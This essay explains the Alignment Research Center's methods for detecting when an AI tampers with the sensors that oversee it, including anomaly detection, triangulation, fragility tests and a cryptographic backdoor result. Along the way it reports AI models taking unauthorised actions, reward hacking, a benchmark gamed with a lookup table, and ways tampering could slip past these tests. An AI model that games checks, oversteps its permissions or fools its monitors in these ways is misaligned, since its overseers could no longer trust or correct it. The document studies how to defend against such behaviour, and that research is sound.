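One remedy is to use a small reference set and check every case in it thoroughly. If people draw n cases at random and find no tampering, they can be 95% confident that the rate of tampering is below about 3/n. They need about 3,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. The calculation assumes that the checks never miss tampering. It also covers only how often tampering happened, not how much probability the predictor gave to tampering in cases where there was none.

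Opening the vault and weighing the diamond is a much more thorough check than watching a video. But the Alignment Research Center notes that people learn nothing from an experiment if someone has tampered with the equipment that carries it out or the instruments that record its result. A person might believe they were opening the vault while seeing something else. One possible safeguard is to run the check with the same sensors and equipment that the AI uses to act in the world, since tampering with those should hamper the AI too.

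Careful checking also takes time. After its models took unauthorised actions in security tests, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At the start of September, some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Finding problems in a model's general behaviour is harder than deciding whether one diamond is real, but Anthropic had strong reasons to find them.

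Xu suggests starting with a network with random weights, which can't tamper because it takes no coherent actions. If the diamond looks safe while this network runs the vault, it is almost certainly safe, so developers don't have to detect clever tampering in these first cases. They could then check whether the diamond looks safe for the same reason when a more capable system runs the vault. But a random network doesn't defend the vault, so the first cases include only diamonds that stayed safe without the AI's help. Xu says people still need, at some point, a way to know that the capable system isn't hacking the sensors.

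If developers use training to penalise the cheating they find, they may be left with the kind they can't find. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses six toy environments in which a monitor can detect only some versions of a hack. Penalties failed to suppress the undetectable version. The researchers chose the environments to have this property, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often. Removing a case from the reference set doesn't create the same pressure, as long as nobody also uses the reviewers' verdict to train the model.

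### Observations that fewer fakes can pass

Another remedy is to set stricter requirements for the observations, so that tampering succeeds less often and makes up a smaller share of the good results. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tightening the test environments reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the stricter conditions did not hinder honest work.

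The Avalon-M1 audit includes a similar success. One submission that was supposed to be a compiler relied on a table of stored answers. It scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. The environment already changed the names and spacing in the test programs to catch this trick, but the table still matched all 518 of them. When Zarov and colleagues also rewrote parts of the programs' code without changing what it did, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs.

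That fix worked because they had found the table and knew how it matched programs. The downloads from GitHub show what can happen when another route is still open. A lower rate of known exploits is good evidence that those exploits have become rarer, but it doesn't limit how many others may have gone unrecognised. The remaining fakes are also likely to be the most convincing.

Stricter observations require a new reference set as well. If the owner adds a sixth camera to a vault that had five, Xu expects the AI system to ignore the new camera when choosing actions, because the old explanation concerns only the first five. The owner would have to collect new cases in which the diamond looks safe on all six. The first five cameras could help label those cases, so Xu suggests adding sensors gradually. If the owner replaced all the cameras at once, they would have no familiar view to check the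 new ones against.

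## Honest outcomes that come about in a new way

Even with an error-free reference set, the test can make the opposite mistake and reject a plan that really protects the diamond. It flags any good image that is produced in a way too rare among the trusted cases to count as normal. This is a problem because an AI system guarding a vault may well need to do something new.

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, a reader called Vaniver argued that important cases are typically like this. Someone looking for a new cancer drug can't ask for one that works for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied, much as Xu does about the diamond, that the patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason but can stay healthy for any reason. To use that distinction, the test has to separate what keeps the patient healthy from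 what makes the patient look healthy. The procedure described so far treats both as parts of one explanation.

### Three routes to the same picture

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the problem with a causal graph, a set of events joined by arrows, in which an event happens if at least one of the events pointing to it happens. The diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera, and there are three ways for both instruments to give good readings:

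1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond. It is safe, and the camera and the plate show this.
2. Someone tries to steal the diamond, and a clever defence stops them. It is safe, and the camera and the plate show this.
3. Someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera and the plate so that both still look right.

Suppose that nobody tried to steal anything in any of the trusted cases. The predictor still gave some probability to other ways of getting good readings. Perhaps 0.1% of the good readings it forecast come from the AI stopping a thief, and another 0.1% from a thief fooling both instruments. With a tolerance of 0.5%, a sub-explanation can leave out both of these, because "nobody tried" explains 99.8% of the regularity by itself. But "nobody tried" doesn't explain a new case of either kind, so both kinds score zero.

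ARC comments that the anomaly detection may work "too well." It catches the tampering, but it also flags a creative defence as equally suspicious. When a thief comes, a planner that relies on these scores has no reason to choose stopping the thief over faking the readings.

The same thing happens in the Game of Life. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps producing gliders, and each can travel from sensor A to sensor B in the ordinary way. Most people would say that a glider caused the resulting A-B pattern. But in the scientists' explanation, gliders form by chance in the random starting grid, and a glider from a gun forms differently, so Christiano expects the test to flag the A-B pattern. He thinks an anomaly detector should flag it, but the scientists wanted to detect gliders.

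If the scientists had examples of glider guns, they could add them to the trusted cases, but Christiano points out that they may have no way to get any. Glider guns may appear only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool whoever labels the examples. The owner of the vault has the same problem with any defence too sophisticated for people to check.

The former ARC researcher gives a more extravagant example. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, though none of the trusted cases involves nanobots. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots after they grab the diamond but before they leave the vault, so the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that anyone could draw a boundary that counts this event as usual but still excludes sensor tampering.

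### How common the false alarms would be

His colleagues at ARC agreed that a test based only on examples would probably flag a case like the nanobots, but they disagreed with him about how strange an event would have to be to cause a false alarm. He expected constant false alarms, even when a robber used a somewhat different type of drill, while others expected them only for more outlandish events. He also wondered whether they really disagreed, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

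In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu gives a reason to expect fewer of these cases: an AI may handle a new input with a mechanism it already uses. An AI that has learned to add may use the same algorithm on two numbers larger than any it has seen. Likewise, an AI journalist covering an unprecedented coup might describe what its camera footage shows, as it always has. Xu would want the test to flag the journalist only if it started doing something else, such as making the story up.

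Filan objected that someone learning chess has to think about tempo and position, perhaps for the first time, and that this is the same kind of reasoning as before only if it is described very generally. At that level of generality, an AI that behaves well until it can take over is also doing the same thing throughout. Xu called this an extremely valid objection. If the test describes reasoning loosely enough to accept new defences, it may also accept a betrayal.

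How much the false alarms matter depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to catch an AI that suddenly turns on its owners while doing otherwise ordinary work, Xu suggests flagging everything new and having people inspect it. They can add whatever proves harmless to a list of accepted mechanisms. Inspection takes time and requires people who can judge what they find. This approach would not help if a meteor were heading for Earth and only a strange plan, carried out immediately, could deflect it.

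ARC also thinks that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still achieve superhuman results in many cases, including solutions no human could understand, as long as the good readings come about in the usual way. But Christiano concedes that a method that rejects every unusual glider would not solve ELK. In 2023, Xu predicted that the whole approach would most likely fail, but that if it did work in familiar situations, it would probably work in new ones too.

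### The latest common cause

ARC's proposed repair uses two sensors, because the problem doesn't seem fixable with only one. A camera image of the diamond has a long causal history that includes the absence of thieves, the safety of the diamond and the light that reaches the lens. "The normal reason" refers to this whole history, and nothing identifies the diamond's safety as the part the owner cares about.

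A second sensor helps to pick out the diamond's safety from the other causes of the camera's reading. The causal histories of the camera's reading and the plate's reading overlap up to the last event behind both, which is their latest common cause. On a quiet day, that event is the diamond's being safe. After a successful defence, it is the same event, although the diamond is safe for a different reason. If a thief hacks each instrument, the diamond isn't safe, so the two readings can't both come from its safety. ARC calls this triangulation, by analogy with fixing a position by sighting it from two places.

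To turn the idea into a test, let *a* be the event that the camera looks good and *b* the event that the plate looks good. For a new case x, the test considers every sub-explanation that meets three conditions:

1. It explains at least 1 − ε of "*a* and *b*" in the trusted cases.
2. It explains why *a* happens in x.
3. It explains why *b* happens in x.

The score is the smallest share of "*a* and *b*" in x that any of these sub-explanations accounts for.

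Without conditions 2 and 3, this would be the original test applied to two sensors. The added conditions prevent the test from flagging a clever defence just because a sub-explanation leaves it out, since such a sub-explanation can't explain why the camera shows a diamond on the night of the attempted theft. They also leave fewer sub-explanations to choose from, so the lowest score can only rise or stay the same. The repair therefore never adds a false alarm, but it might miss some tampering that the original test would have caught.

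Xu works through an example with five levers. A robber is coming, which never happened in the trusted cases. Turning on the first three levers builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth lever makes sensor 1 report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for sensor 2. Each lever costs $1, so the wall costs $3 and the tampering costs $2. A planner that picks the cheapest way to get good readings will tamper. The original test can't distinguish the two plans because it flags both.

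With the added conditions, the plans get different scores. For the tampering plan, a sub-explanation can include lever 4's effect on sensor 1, lever 5's effect on sensor 2, and the assumption that the two sensors never give false readings at once. It then explains each reading but not the two together. For the wall, a sub-explanation can't explain either reading unless it includes the wall and the robber's failure. These imply that a diamond is in the vault, and the trusted cases force the sub-explanation to include the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors. So it must also explain the two readings together.

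The assumption about false readings causes very little error in the trusted cases. Suppose a diamond is present in half of them, and when there is no diamond, each sensor independently reports one by mistake once in 1,000 times, so both do once in a million times. An explanation that assumes this never happens fails to account for about one in a million of the trusted cases where both sensors report a diamond, but in the case with levers 4 and 5, it fails to account for any of the joint reading.

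Filan found it odd that anything could explain why each sensor is on without explaining why both are on, and Xu agreed that it sounds absurd. In ordinary logic, if each sensor is on, then both are. But a heuristic argument gives an estimate and need not include every conclusion that follows from its parts. It can explain each sensor separately and still treat the two as independent until another step connects them. The test depends on which of these connecting steps an explanation may omit.

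### Following the variance and covariance

ARC describes the connecting steps in terms of variance, which measures how much a quantity varies, and covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. In Xu's example of the camera and the scale, if we ignore false readings, both report a diamond in 50% of cases, compared with 25% if they were independent. The covariance is the difference:

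0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

If we write 1 when the diamond is present and 0 when it is absent, the variance of this value is 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. All the covariance between the sensors comes from the diamond's variance.

For the vault, ARC hopes to find a sub-explanation that keeps nearly every link in the causal graph and drops only one:

| Link | Kept or dropped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Kept | It explains the trusted cases |
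| Clever defence → diamond safe | Kept | It explains each reading after a defence |
| Diamond safe → camera looks good | Kept | It explains the camera's reading |
| Diamond safe → plate looks good | Kept | It explains the plate's reading |
| Variance of "diamond safe" → covariance of camera and plate | Kept | It explains why the readings agree in the trusted cases |
| Tampering → camera looks good | Kept | It explains the camera's reading after tampering |
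| Tampering → plate looks good | Kept | It explains the plate's reading after tampering |
| Variance of "tampering" → covariance of camera and plate | Dropped | It explains almost none of the agreement in the trusted cases |

When a thief tampers with both instruments, this sub-explanation accounts for the camera's reading and the plate's reading but not for their agreement, so the case gets a low score. A clever defence can't get a low score this way, because any sub-explanation that accounts for the readings and the trusted cases also explains why the instruments agree after the defence. It has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety to explain the readings, and the link from the diamond's safety to the instruments' agreement to explain the trusted cases.

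The trusted cases can make the explanation include that link only if the diamond's safety varies among them. If the diamond were safe every time and the predictor always gave that a probability of 1, the variance would be zero and the readings would have no covariance to explain. The reference set should therefore include some cases in which the diamond was plainly missing and both instruments showed it.

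Glider guns should pass for a similar reason. To explain the A-B correlation in the trusted cases, an argument must include the fact that a glider which passes A and meets no debris will reach B 100 timesteps later. To explain why B fires in the new case, it must also include the fact that a glider passed A and met no debris. An argument that includes both facts predicts the A-B pattern, wherever the glider came from. If two unrelated gliders trigger A and B, an argument can explain each firing separately without explaining the pattern.

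Christiano is less sure about a glider that reaches B only because special machinery travels ahead of it and clears the debris, but he hopes it would count. It is more likely to count if the scientists have identified gliders as the cause of the exact delay of 100 timesteps, because the delay still comes from the glider's ordinary motion, even though its safe passage does not. The case of the first strawberry ever picked by a robot also depends on triangulation. An explanation has to include the robot's careful delivery to account for anything red being on the plate.

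All of this assumes that we can say how much of a correlation an explanation captures in a single case. A correlation is normally a fact about many cases, and Christiano admits that it isn't clear what capturing part of one in a single case means, except perhaps in the layer-by-layer method. By late 2022, ARC had mostly set triangulation aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) used a related idea without formal explanations in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They trained a model to predict every individual measurement but withheld some of the training on the joint result, hoping that the model would link the joint result to the real outcome rather than to tampering with each measurement.

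### When one act reaches both sensors

Tampering takes two levers in Xu's example, but a thief might need only one. Filan raised a version of this problem in which an AI wants the sensors to report a diamond and is very good at getting what it wants. Its intention then explains both readings, so it looks like a common cause, just as the diamond is.

Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed than that. Wanting a result doesn't make a particular action achieve it, so the explanation must still show how the action changed sensor 1 and how it changed sensor 2. Once it includes those steps, a sub-explanation can again assume that they never happen together. He admitted that he found this area confusing, but thought the question was simpler for a system that only predicts than for one that chooses actions.

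His answer agrees with ARC's graph, in which a single event, "tampering", leads to both instruments. A common cause passes the test only if it is responsible for most of the agreement in the trusted cases, because otherwise a sub-explanation can drop its link to the covariance. Christiano treats the acorn the same way. One acorn might set off both A and B, but he expects that an argument can explain each firing without predicting the pattern.

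This works only if the tampering stays separate from the diamond's usual path to the sensors. Suppose the vault's computer combines the raw signals from the camera and the plate into a single "all well" signal, then uses it to produce both readings that the owner sees. The latest common cause of the readings is now the "all well" signal. A thief who sets that signal directly comes in before that point, just as a clever defence comes in before the diamond's safety, so the tampering passes the test. The owner would need to keep the two readings separate all the way to the test. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an extreme version, in which a sensor reading just means whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, so a successful AI rebellion could erase any evidence the sensors had recorded.

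A fake diamond with the right look and weight is also a single cause of both readings. Whether it passes seems to depend on how the predictor represents it. If the predictor tracks look and weight separately, a sub-explanation can include the forger matching each one but leave out the two matches happening together. If the predictor represents only "a diamond-like object on the plate", that object is the latest common cause, and the fake passes.

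An exact atomic replica may be harder still to reject. The arrangement of its atoms determines both its look and its weight. If that arrangement is their latest common cause, the copying happens earlier in the causal chain, so the replica passes the test. Christiano argued against the replica strawberry on the grounds that a copying machine could have reproduced some properties and not others, which assumes that the explanation treats those properties separately. So when the owner loosens the test to accept new ways of keeping a diamond safe, it may also accept new ways of putting a diamond-like object there.

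The reverse danger arises with the defence. If a sub-explanation could split "the diamond is safe" into "safe because nobody came" and "safe because of the defence", it could keep the link to the covariance for days when nobody came and drop it for the defence, and the false alarm would return. Triangulation therefore needs a rule about how finely an explanation can be split, much as the original test did when an irrelevant event could split the glider argument.

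### Removing part of a plan

By the time the former ARC researcher left, the team had a second proposal, which he regards as a descendant of triangulation. It relies on tampering being fragile. If someone carries out only part of a plan to fake several sensors, the sensors' readings are likely to conflict. Doing only part of an honest plan may let the diamond get stolen, but then all the sensors should show that it is gone.

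For example, an honest plan might include locking the vault door. Without that step, the robber takes the diamond, and every camera shows an empty pedestal. A dishonest plan might include hacking two cameras. Without one of the hacks, one camera shows a diamond and the other shows the empty pedestal.

The proposed test takes a plan, removes some of its actions and asks what the predictor would then forecast. If any selection of the remaining actions leads to contradictory readings, the test flags the plan. Xu's levers make this easy to check, since there are so few of them. With the robber on the way, the results are:

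| Levers turned on | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Only one or two of 1, 2 and 3 | No diamond | No diamond | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Only 4 | Diamond | No diamond | No |
| Only 5 | No diamond | Diamond | No |

The wall passes because a partial wall doesn't stop a thief, so both sensors report the theft. The tampering fails because using either lever alone makes the sensors contradict each other. Unlike the original test, this one doesn't depend on whether anybody has built a wall before, so nanobots shouldn't fail it just for being new.

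Roger and colleagues similarly treat inconsistent measurements as a sign that something like tampering has happened. They also consider a dataset much less realistic if failed tampering attempts leave no strong evidence.

The former ARC researcher calls the fragility proposal clever and thinks it might be useful in some cases, but he has four objections. The most basic is that nobody knows how to carry it out, or why ARC's explanations would help. If plans were in English, researchers could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again, without needing a theory of explanation. A plan in a machine's own notation is harder to edit, but they could still delete or change parts of it at random, or add noise to the AI's activations, and look for contradictions. He finds such experiments very promising but doesn't see what they have to do with the rest of ARC's research.

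He acknowledges that he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that a better version might remove parts of the *explanation* for why a plan works rather than any of its actions. Triangulation partly illustrates this, because a sub-explanation that keeps the effect of tampering on each instrument but drops its effect on their agreement separates the effects of tampering without changing the plan. But he never understood how this kind of removal would work in general. An honest defence succeeds partly because gravity stays constant, and he doesn't know whether the predicted readings would still agree if someone removed that fact from the explanation.

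### Too many subsets

Another objection is that a plan has too many subsets of actions to try them all. A plan with 100 separate actions has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. The former researcher isn't very worried about this, because he expects an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones.

A simple calculation supports him for crude tampering. Suppose a thief's accomplice hacks each of two cameras in two independent ways, so that removing any single action changes nothing. If we instead remove each action with a probability of one half, the chance that both hacks on the first camera disappear is 1/4, and the chance that at least one hack on the second camera remains is 3/4. The cameras then contradict each other. Counting the reverse case as well, the chance of a contradiction is

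2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8

Ten random attempts would miss the tampering less than 1% of the time. But a planner that searches for plans that pass the test could make contradictions much rarer. The easiest way would be to control every camera with a single action. Nobody can remove half of an action, so the cameras would always agree.

### Tampering by someone else

Such actions include hiring people or building another AI to do the tampering. If the vault's AI pays a competent crew to make all the cameras show a diamond, the crew will probably fake every camera, and if it doesn't pay them, they will fake none. The cameras agree either way, just as they do whether or not the AI pays honest guards.

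In this case, removing parts of the explanation might work when removing actions doesn't. The explanation could include one step where the crew fakes the first camera and another where they fake the second. Dropping either step would then reveal the contradiction, even though the AI's plan contained only a payment.

The former researcher doubts that the explanation will always contain such steps. People rarely explain what others do in that much detail. We expect food on the shelves of a shop because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, and we don't need to know which lorry brought it. A predictor might likewise predict good camera images on the grounds that a competent crew has agreed to produce them. That explanation fits honest guards and a crew of forgers equally well. It also lacks the separate steps for sensor 1 and sensor 2 that Xu's answer to Filan needs.

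Christiano earlier thought that researchers could address delegation later. ARC notes that many plans for tampering are frightening only because they involve creating an outside agent to do the work, and people could supervise an AI's actions closely for signs of this. The outside agent must also do something deliberate to fool the sensors. ARC thought it plausible that a method for recognising deliberate tampering would extend to outside agents if it worked without them. It therefore advised against abandoning an approach too early because of examples involving delegation. "Separate tactics" can often handle these examples, though ARC accepted that someone would eventually have to confront them.

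In 2026, Christiano accepted the difficulty in a reply to the former researcher and narrowed what ARC promises. He wrote that if an AI builds another AI to do a job, both people and the AI that built it will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC does not guarantee that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors, or in meeting any other challenge. It hopes to help AI researchers with that problem the same way it tries to help human researchers, by finding good techniques for them to use.

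This is a reasonable limit on a theory of what a predictor knows. If the predictor can't tell whether the hired crew will guard the diamond or fake the cameras, no test can extract the answer from it. But a planner could still choose to hire the crew, because the forecast looks good and the explanation contains no step that anyone recognises as tampering. The owner would need another rule against plans whose success depends on agents that the predictor understands only through their goals.

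### A thief who also tampers

The last of the four objections concerns an honest AI with a more capable opponent. Suppose the thief plans to take the diamond and hack both cameras to hide the theft. The vault's AI responds by guarding the diamond, protecting camera 1 and protecting camera 2. The AI's full plan works, and both cameras correctly show a diamond.

There are eight ways to keep or remove these actions. In the four that keep the guard on the diamond, the diamond stays and both cameras show it, whether or not the thief hacks them. In the other four, the thief takes the diamond. If the AI protects both cameras, both show an empty pedestal, and if it protects neither, both show a fake. If it protects only one, that camera shows the empty pedestal while the other shows a fake. The cameras therefore contradict each other in two of the eight cases, and the test flags an AI that has done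 nothing wrong.

ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when the former researcher described the proposal. He considers it somewhat serious, but less serious than the lack of any method for carrying out the idea. The problem can arise even without tampering by thieves. If an honest plan includes repairing a broken camera, removing the repair could leave that camera blank while the other shows the diamond.

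Triangulation may handle the thief case better than the fragility test does. It uses only what actually happens, which is that the thief's hacks fail and both cameras record light from the diamond. A sub-explanation can't attribute either image to a hack that never succeeded, so it has to include the diamond's safety, and therefore the reason the cameras agree. The fragility test gives a false alarm because it also depends on what the thief would have done to a camera if the AI had left it unprotected.

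## When no efficient test separates the two mechanisms

Every form of the test described so far requires someone to work out whether an explanation covers a new forecast. In the Game of Life, this means checking a handful of cells, but in a large network it could take more computation than anyone could ever carry out. A hacked camera and a real diamond would then still involve different mechanisms, but no feasible calculation on the predictor would reveal which one was behind a given forecast. ARC explored this possibility in late 2022 with an example from number theory.

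### A primality test with false positives

The seventeenth-century mathematician Pierre de Fermat observed that if n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for any whole number a. Mathematicians write this as aⁿ ≡ a (mod n).

The Fermat test uses this rule in reverse. It picks a random base a smaller than n and passes n if aⁿ ≡ a (mod n). Repeated squaring makes the calculation quick even when n has hundreds of digits. Every prime passes, and nearly every composite number (a product of smaller numbers) fails with some base. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with base 2 but fails with base 3, because 3³⁴¹ leaves a remainder of 168 instead of 3 when divided by 341.

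The number 561 passes Fermat's test for every base a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat's rule also implies that if a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 for each of these primes that doesn't divide a, and multiplying by a gives a⁵⁶¹ the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, both remainders are 0. All three primes therefore divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and so does their product, 561. The number 341 fails the test for some bases because 31 is one of its prime factors and 31 − 1 = 30 doesn't divide 340.

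Mathematicians call composites like 561 Carmichael numbers. A number n with no repeated prime factor passes the test with every base exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. The prime 563 meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, whereas 561 meets it through what ARC calls "a bunch of favorable coincidences."

A stronger test, Rabin–Miller, can tell them apart. If n is an odd prime, only two remainders give 1 when squared: 1 and n − 1. The test therefore starts from aⁿ⁻¹ ≡ 1 and keeps halving the exponent for as long as it is even and the result is still 1. With n = 561 and a = 2, it gives:

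2⁵⁶⁰ ≡ 1, 2²⁸⁰ ≡ 1, 2¹⁴⁰ ≡ 67 (mod 561)

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 squared is 1 modulo 561, even though 67 is neither 1 nor 560. That can't happen with a prime modulus, so 561 must be composite. The test can miss a composite number with some bases, but trying a few random bases makes a mistake very unlikely.

### From numbers to the vault

Suppose mathematicians had only the Fermat test. They notice that some numbers always pass and introduce the idea of a prime to explain this. They then ask an AI for a large prime with some further property P, and the AI searches for a number that passes the test and has P. If P is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number, which is a composite that passes with every base. In the extreme case where P is "a multiple of 17 larger than 17", no prime has P, and the smallest number that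 has P and passes with every base is 561.

The parts of the example correspond to parts of the vault:

| Number theory | The vault |
|---|---|
| A number n | A plan |
| n passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond |
| n is prime | The diamond stays in the vault |
| n is a Carmichael number | Someone tampers with the sensors |
| A search for a number that passes and has property P | A planner's search for a workable plan with a good forecast |
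| The Rabin–Miller test | An efficient test for tampering, if there is one |

Because Carmichael numbers are rare, the tolerance ε lets the five-step procedure give the right verdict on them in principle, but the procedure provides no feasible way to reach that verdict for large numbers. Below 10,000, there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so Carmichael numbers make up about 0.6% of the numbers that pass with every base. At a tolerance of 1%, the sub-explanation "n is prime" accounts for enough of the passes, and it doesn't cover 561. To score a new number, however, someone has to find out whether it is prime. Anyone can factor 561 by hand, but without a good primality test, a number with several hundred digits and no small factors would be infeasible to classify.

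The example also weakens one argument for ELK. The 2021 report argued that a predictor that correctly forecasts a hacked camera's images must represent the hack in some form. The Fermat test correctly computes that 561 passes, but the computation never uses the factors 3, 11 or 17. If a predictor could forecast a hacked camera's images in a similar way, it might not represent the hack at all.

### The odds of a general principle

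ARC's preferred plan in 2022 was to show that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. ARC would then only need to show that tampering always counts as a distinct mechanism. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some precise version of this principle is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, which he considered high enough to keep working on it.

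He doubted the principle mainly because it is so broad. It would apply to every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and the physics of changing systems as well as for neural networks, and he had never seen anything much like it. He also gave examples of calculations that depend on a hidden structure without revealing it. Suppose a manager wants to know whether every worker can have a different job that they are able to do. The manager can fill in a grid with random numbers where a worker can do a job and zeros elsewhere, then calculate the grid's determinant. If it isn't zero, such an assignment exists, but the calculation doesn't show who gets which job.

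On the other hand, it would be odd for a structure inside a circuit to affect what the circuit does and yet be undetectable. Christiano also knew of no function that could produce the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known efficient way to tell which was at work. Primality came closest, but good tests exist for it. He gave the lack of examples little weight, because counterexamples are hard to find when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms," and people might adjust the definition to exclude any that turned up.

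If tampering were impossible to detect efficiently, other methods would fail along with the normal-reason test. The Alignment Research Center points out that developers couldn't train an honest reporter even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated scenes. Rewarding honest answers doesn't help if no network of a feasible size can compute them. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. Researchers might understand every step of the Fermat test and still be unable to tell which large numbers are prime.

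ARC also expects trouble for debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate works best when people can follow the ideas behind a plan, but the most accurate predictor might be one nobody can follow. A developer who insisted on understandable predictors might end up with a weaker system instead of a dangerous one. ARC considers this the better outcome, though it could still be catastrophic if other developers didn't do the same.

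### Whether a test exists and whether anyone can find it

In the comments on ARC's post, Joe Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish mechanisms" could mean either of two things:

- **Existence:** for a given predictor, there is an efficient program that takes a forecast and identifies the mechanism behind it.
- **Discoverability:** there is an efficient procedure that takes any predictor and produces such a program.

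An efficient test can exist without being discoverable. For primes, a good test exists, but nobody knows a general method that would derive it from the Fermat test. A test that nobody can find won't help the vault's owner protect the diamond.

Benton suspected that for some circuits, no efficient test separates the two mechanisms. He argued that such a test must nevertheless exist for tampering if anyone is to align an AI that might tamper, since otherwise no efficient algorithm could tell good outcomes from faked ones. He therefore preferred to look for features that distinguish tampering from the general case.

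Christiano agreed with much of this but thought that discoverability, taken literally, is too strong a requirement, because someone could scramble a circuit so that nobody could work out how it operates. He wanted a weaker version in which the procedure also receives some advice about the predictor, and learning the advice is no harder than learning the predictor was. If training can find a scrambled circuit, he reasoned, it should also be able to find the unscrambled one. He still cared about existence, because its difficulty was the main reason to think that even the weaker version might be impossible.

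Primality testing shows how demanding the weaker version is. Rabin–Miller resembles the Fermat test but is more complicated, so a training process could easily learn the Fermat test and never find Rabin–Miller. ARC would like to describe a stronger test using fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test contains. For instance, the description might specify certain parts of the Fermat test and add the instruction "randomize these parts."

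ARC thinks this might work for a test called randomized AKS, which replaces the base a with a + X, where X is a symbol with no particular value. If n is prime, then (a + X)ⁿ ≡ a + Xⁿ (mod n). With n = 3 and a = 1, the left side is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the two middle terms vanish because 3 divides them. With n = 4, the left side is 1 + 4X + 6X² + 4X³ + X⁴, and the 6X² term reduces to 2X² instead of vanishing. Writing out every term would take far too long for a large n, so the test keeps the expression short by replacing Xʳ with 1 for some small number r.

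The history of primality testing is a reason for pessimism. People used Fermat's rule for centuries before anyone found a robust and efficient test in the 1970s. An automatic method for getting from the rule to such a test would have to make that discovery without using any facts about numbers. ARC chose to work on primality largely because it looked like the most hopeless case, so success there would be encouraging.

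### What cryptography rules out

A later theorem bears on discoverability. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a source of random inputs and an original function f, which gives each input the answer 0 or 1.
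2. A trigger x* comes at random from that source.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, which gives the wrong answer on x* but agrees with f on almost every other input.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full code. The attacker's only disadvantage is having to choose f before learning the trigger, which is random. Without this rule, an attacker could choose an f that already had a backdoor at x* and then remove the backdoor to make f*, so the two cases could look exactly alike.

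A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if the attacker changes few enough answers. How few depends on the flexibility of the class of functions, measured by the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender repeatedly relearns the function from a small random sample, which will probably contain none of the changed answers, and predicts the answer for the suspicious input. The defender then compares the majority prediction with the function's actual answer. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, an efficient defender can use the same strategy.

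This method relies only on the function's answers. Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that uses how the function reaches its answers, which is closer to what the vault's owner needs. It works for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and give an answer at the end of each branch. The defender just checks the length of the branch the input follows.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 branches and its inputs are random bit strings. The defender flags any input whose branch receives at most one input in 100,000. This causes false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary inputs, even if all 1,000 branches are that rare. If a backdoor changes fewer than one answer in ten billion, its trigger will nearly always fall on one of these rare branches. This is a small working example of mechanistic anomaly detection, with rare branches in place of rare reasons.

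A similar check can fail on logical formulas, which combine their inputs through "and" and "or" gates. To find a trigger, the check looks for a gate that receives an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each possible combination at least one time in eight on random inputs. With 31 inputs, the formula gives a wrong answer on only one of about two billion possible input settings, yet no gate receives an unusual combination when that happens. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the rare event, so a defender may have to reorganise a computation before examining its parts.

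Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for circuits in general. The attacker starts with a function that uses a secret key to produce answers that look random to anyone without the key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker alters the key so that it works on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. The attacker then writes the opposite answer for x* directly into the program.

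Finally, the attacker obfuscates the code. The proof uses a kind of obfuscation that makes any two programs of the same size and behaviour look alike to every efficient observer, so a defender who receives the result can do hardly better than chance at telling which program it came from.

In Benton's terms, this result rules out discoverability in its literal form but not existence. An efficient test exists for each of these backdoors, since it only has to check whether the input is x*. The attacker could write that test in a single line, but no efficient procedure can take the finished code and an input and reliably reproduce the test's result.

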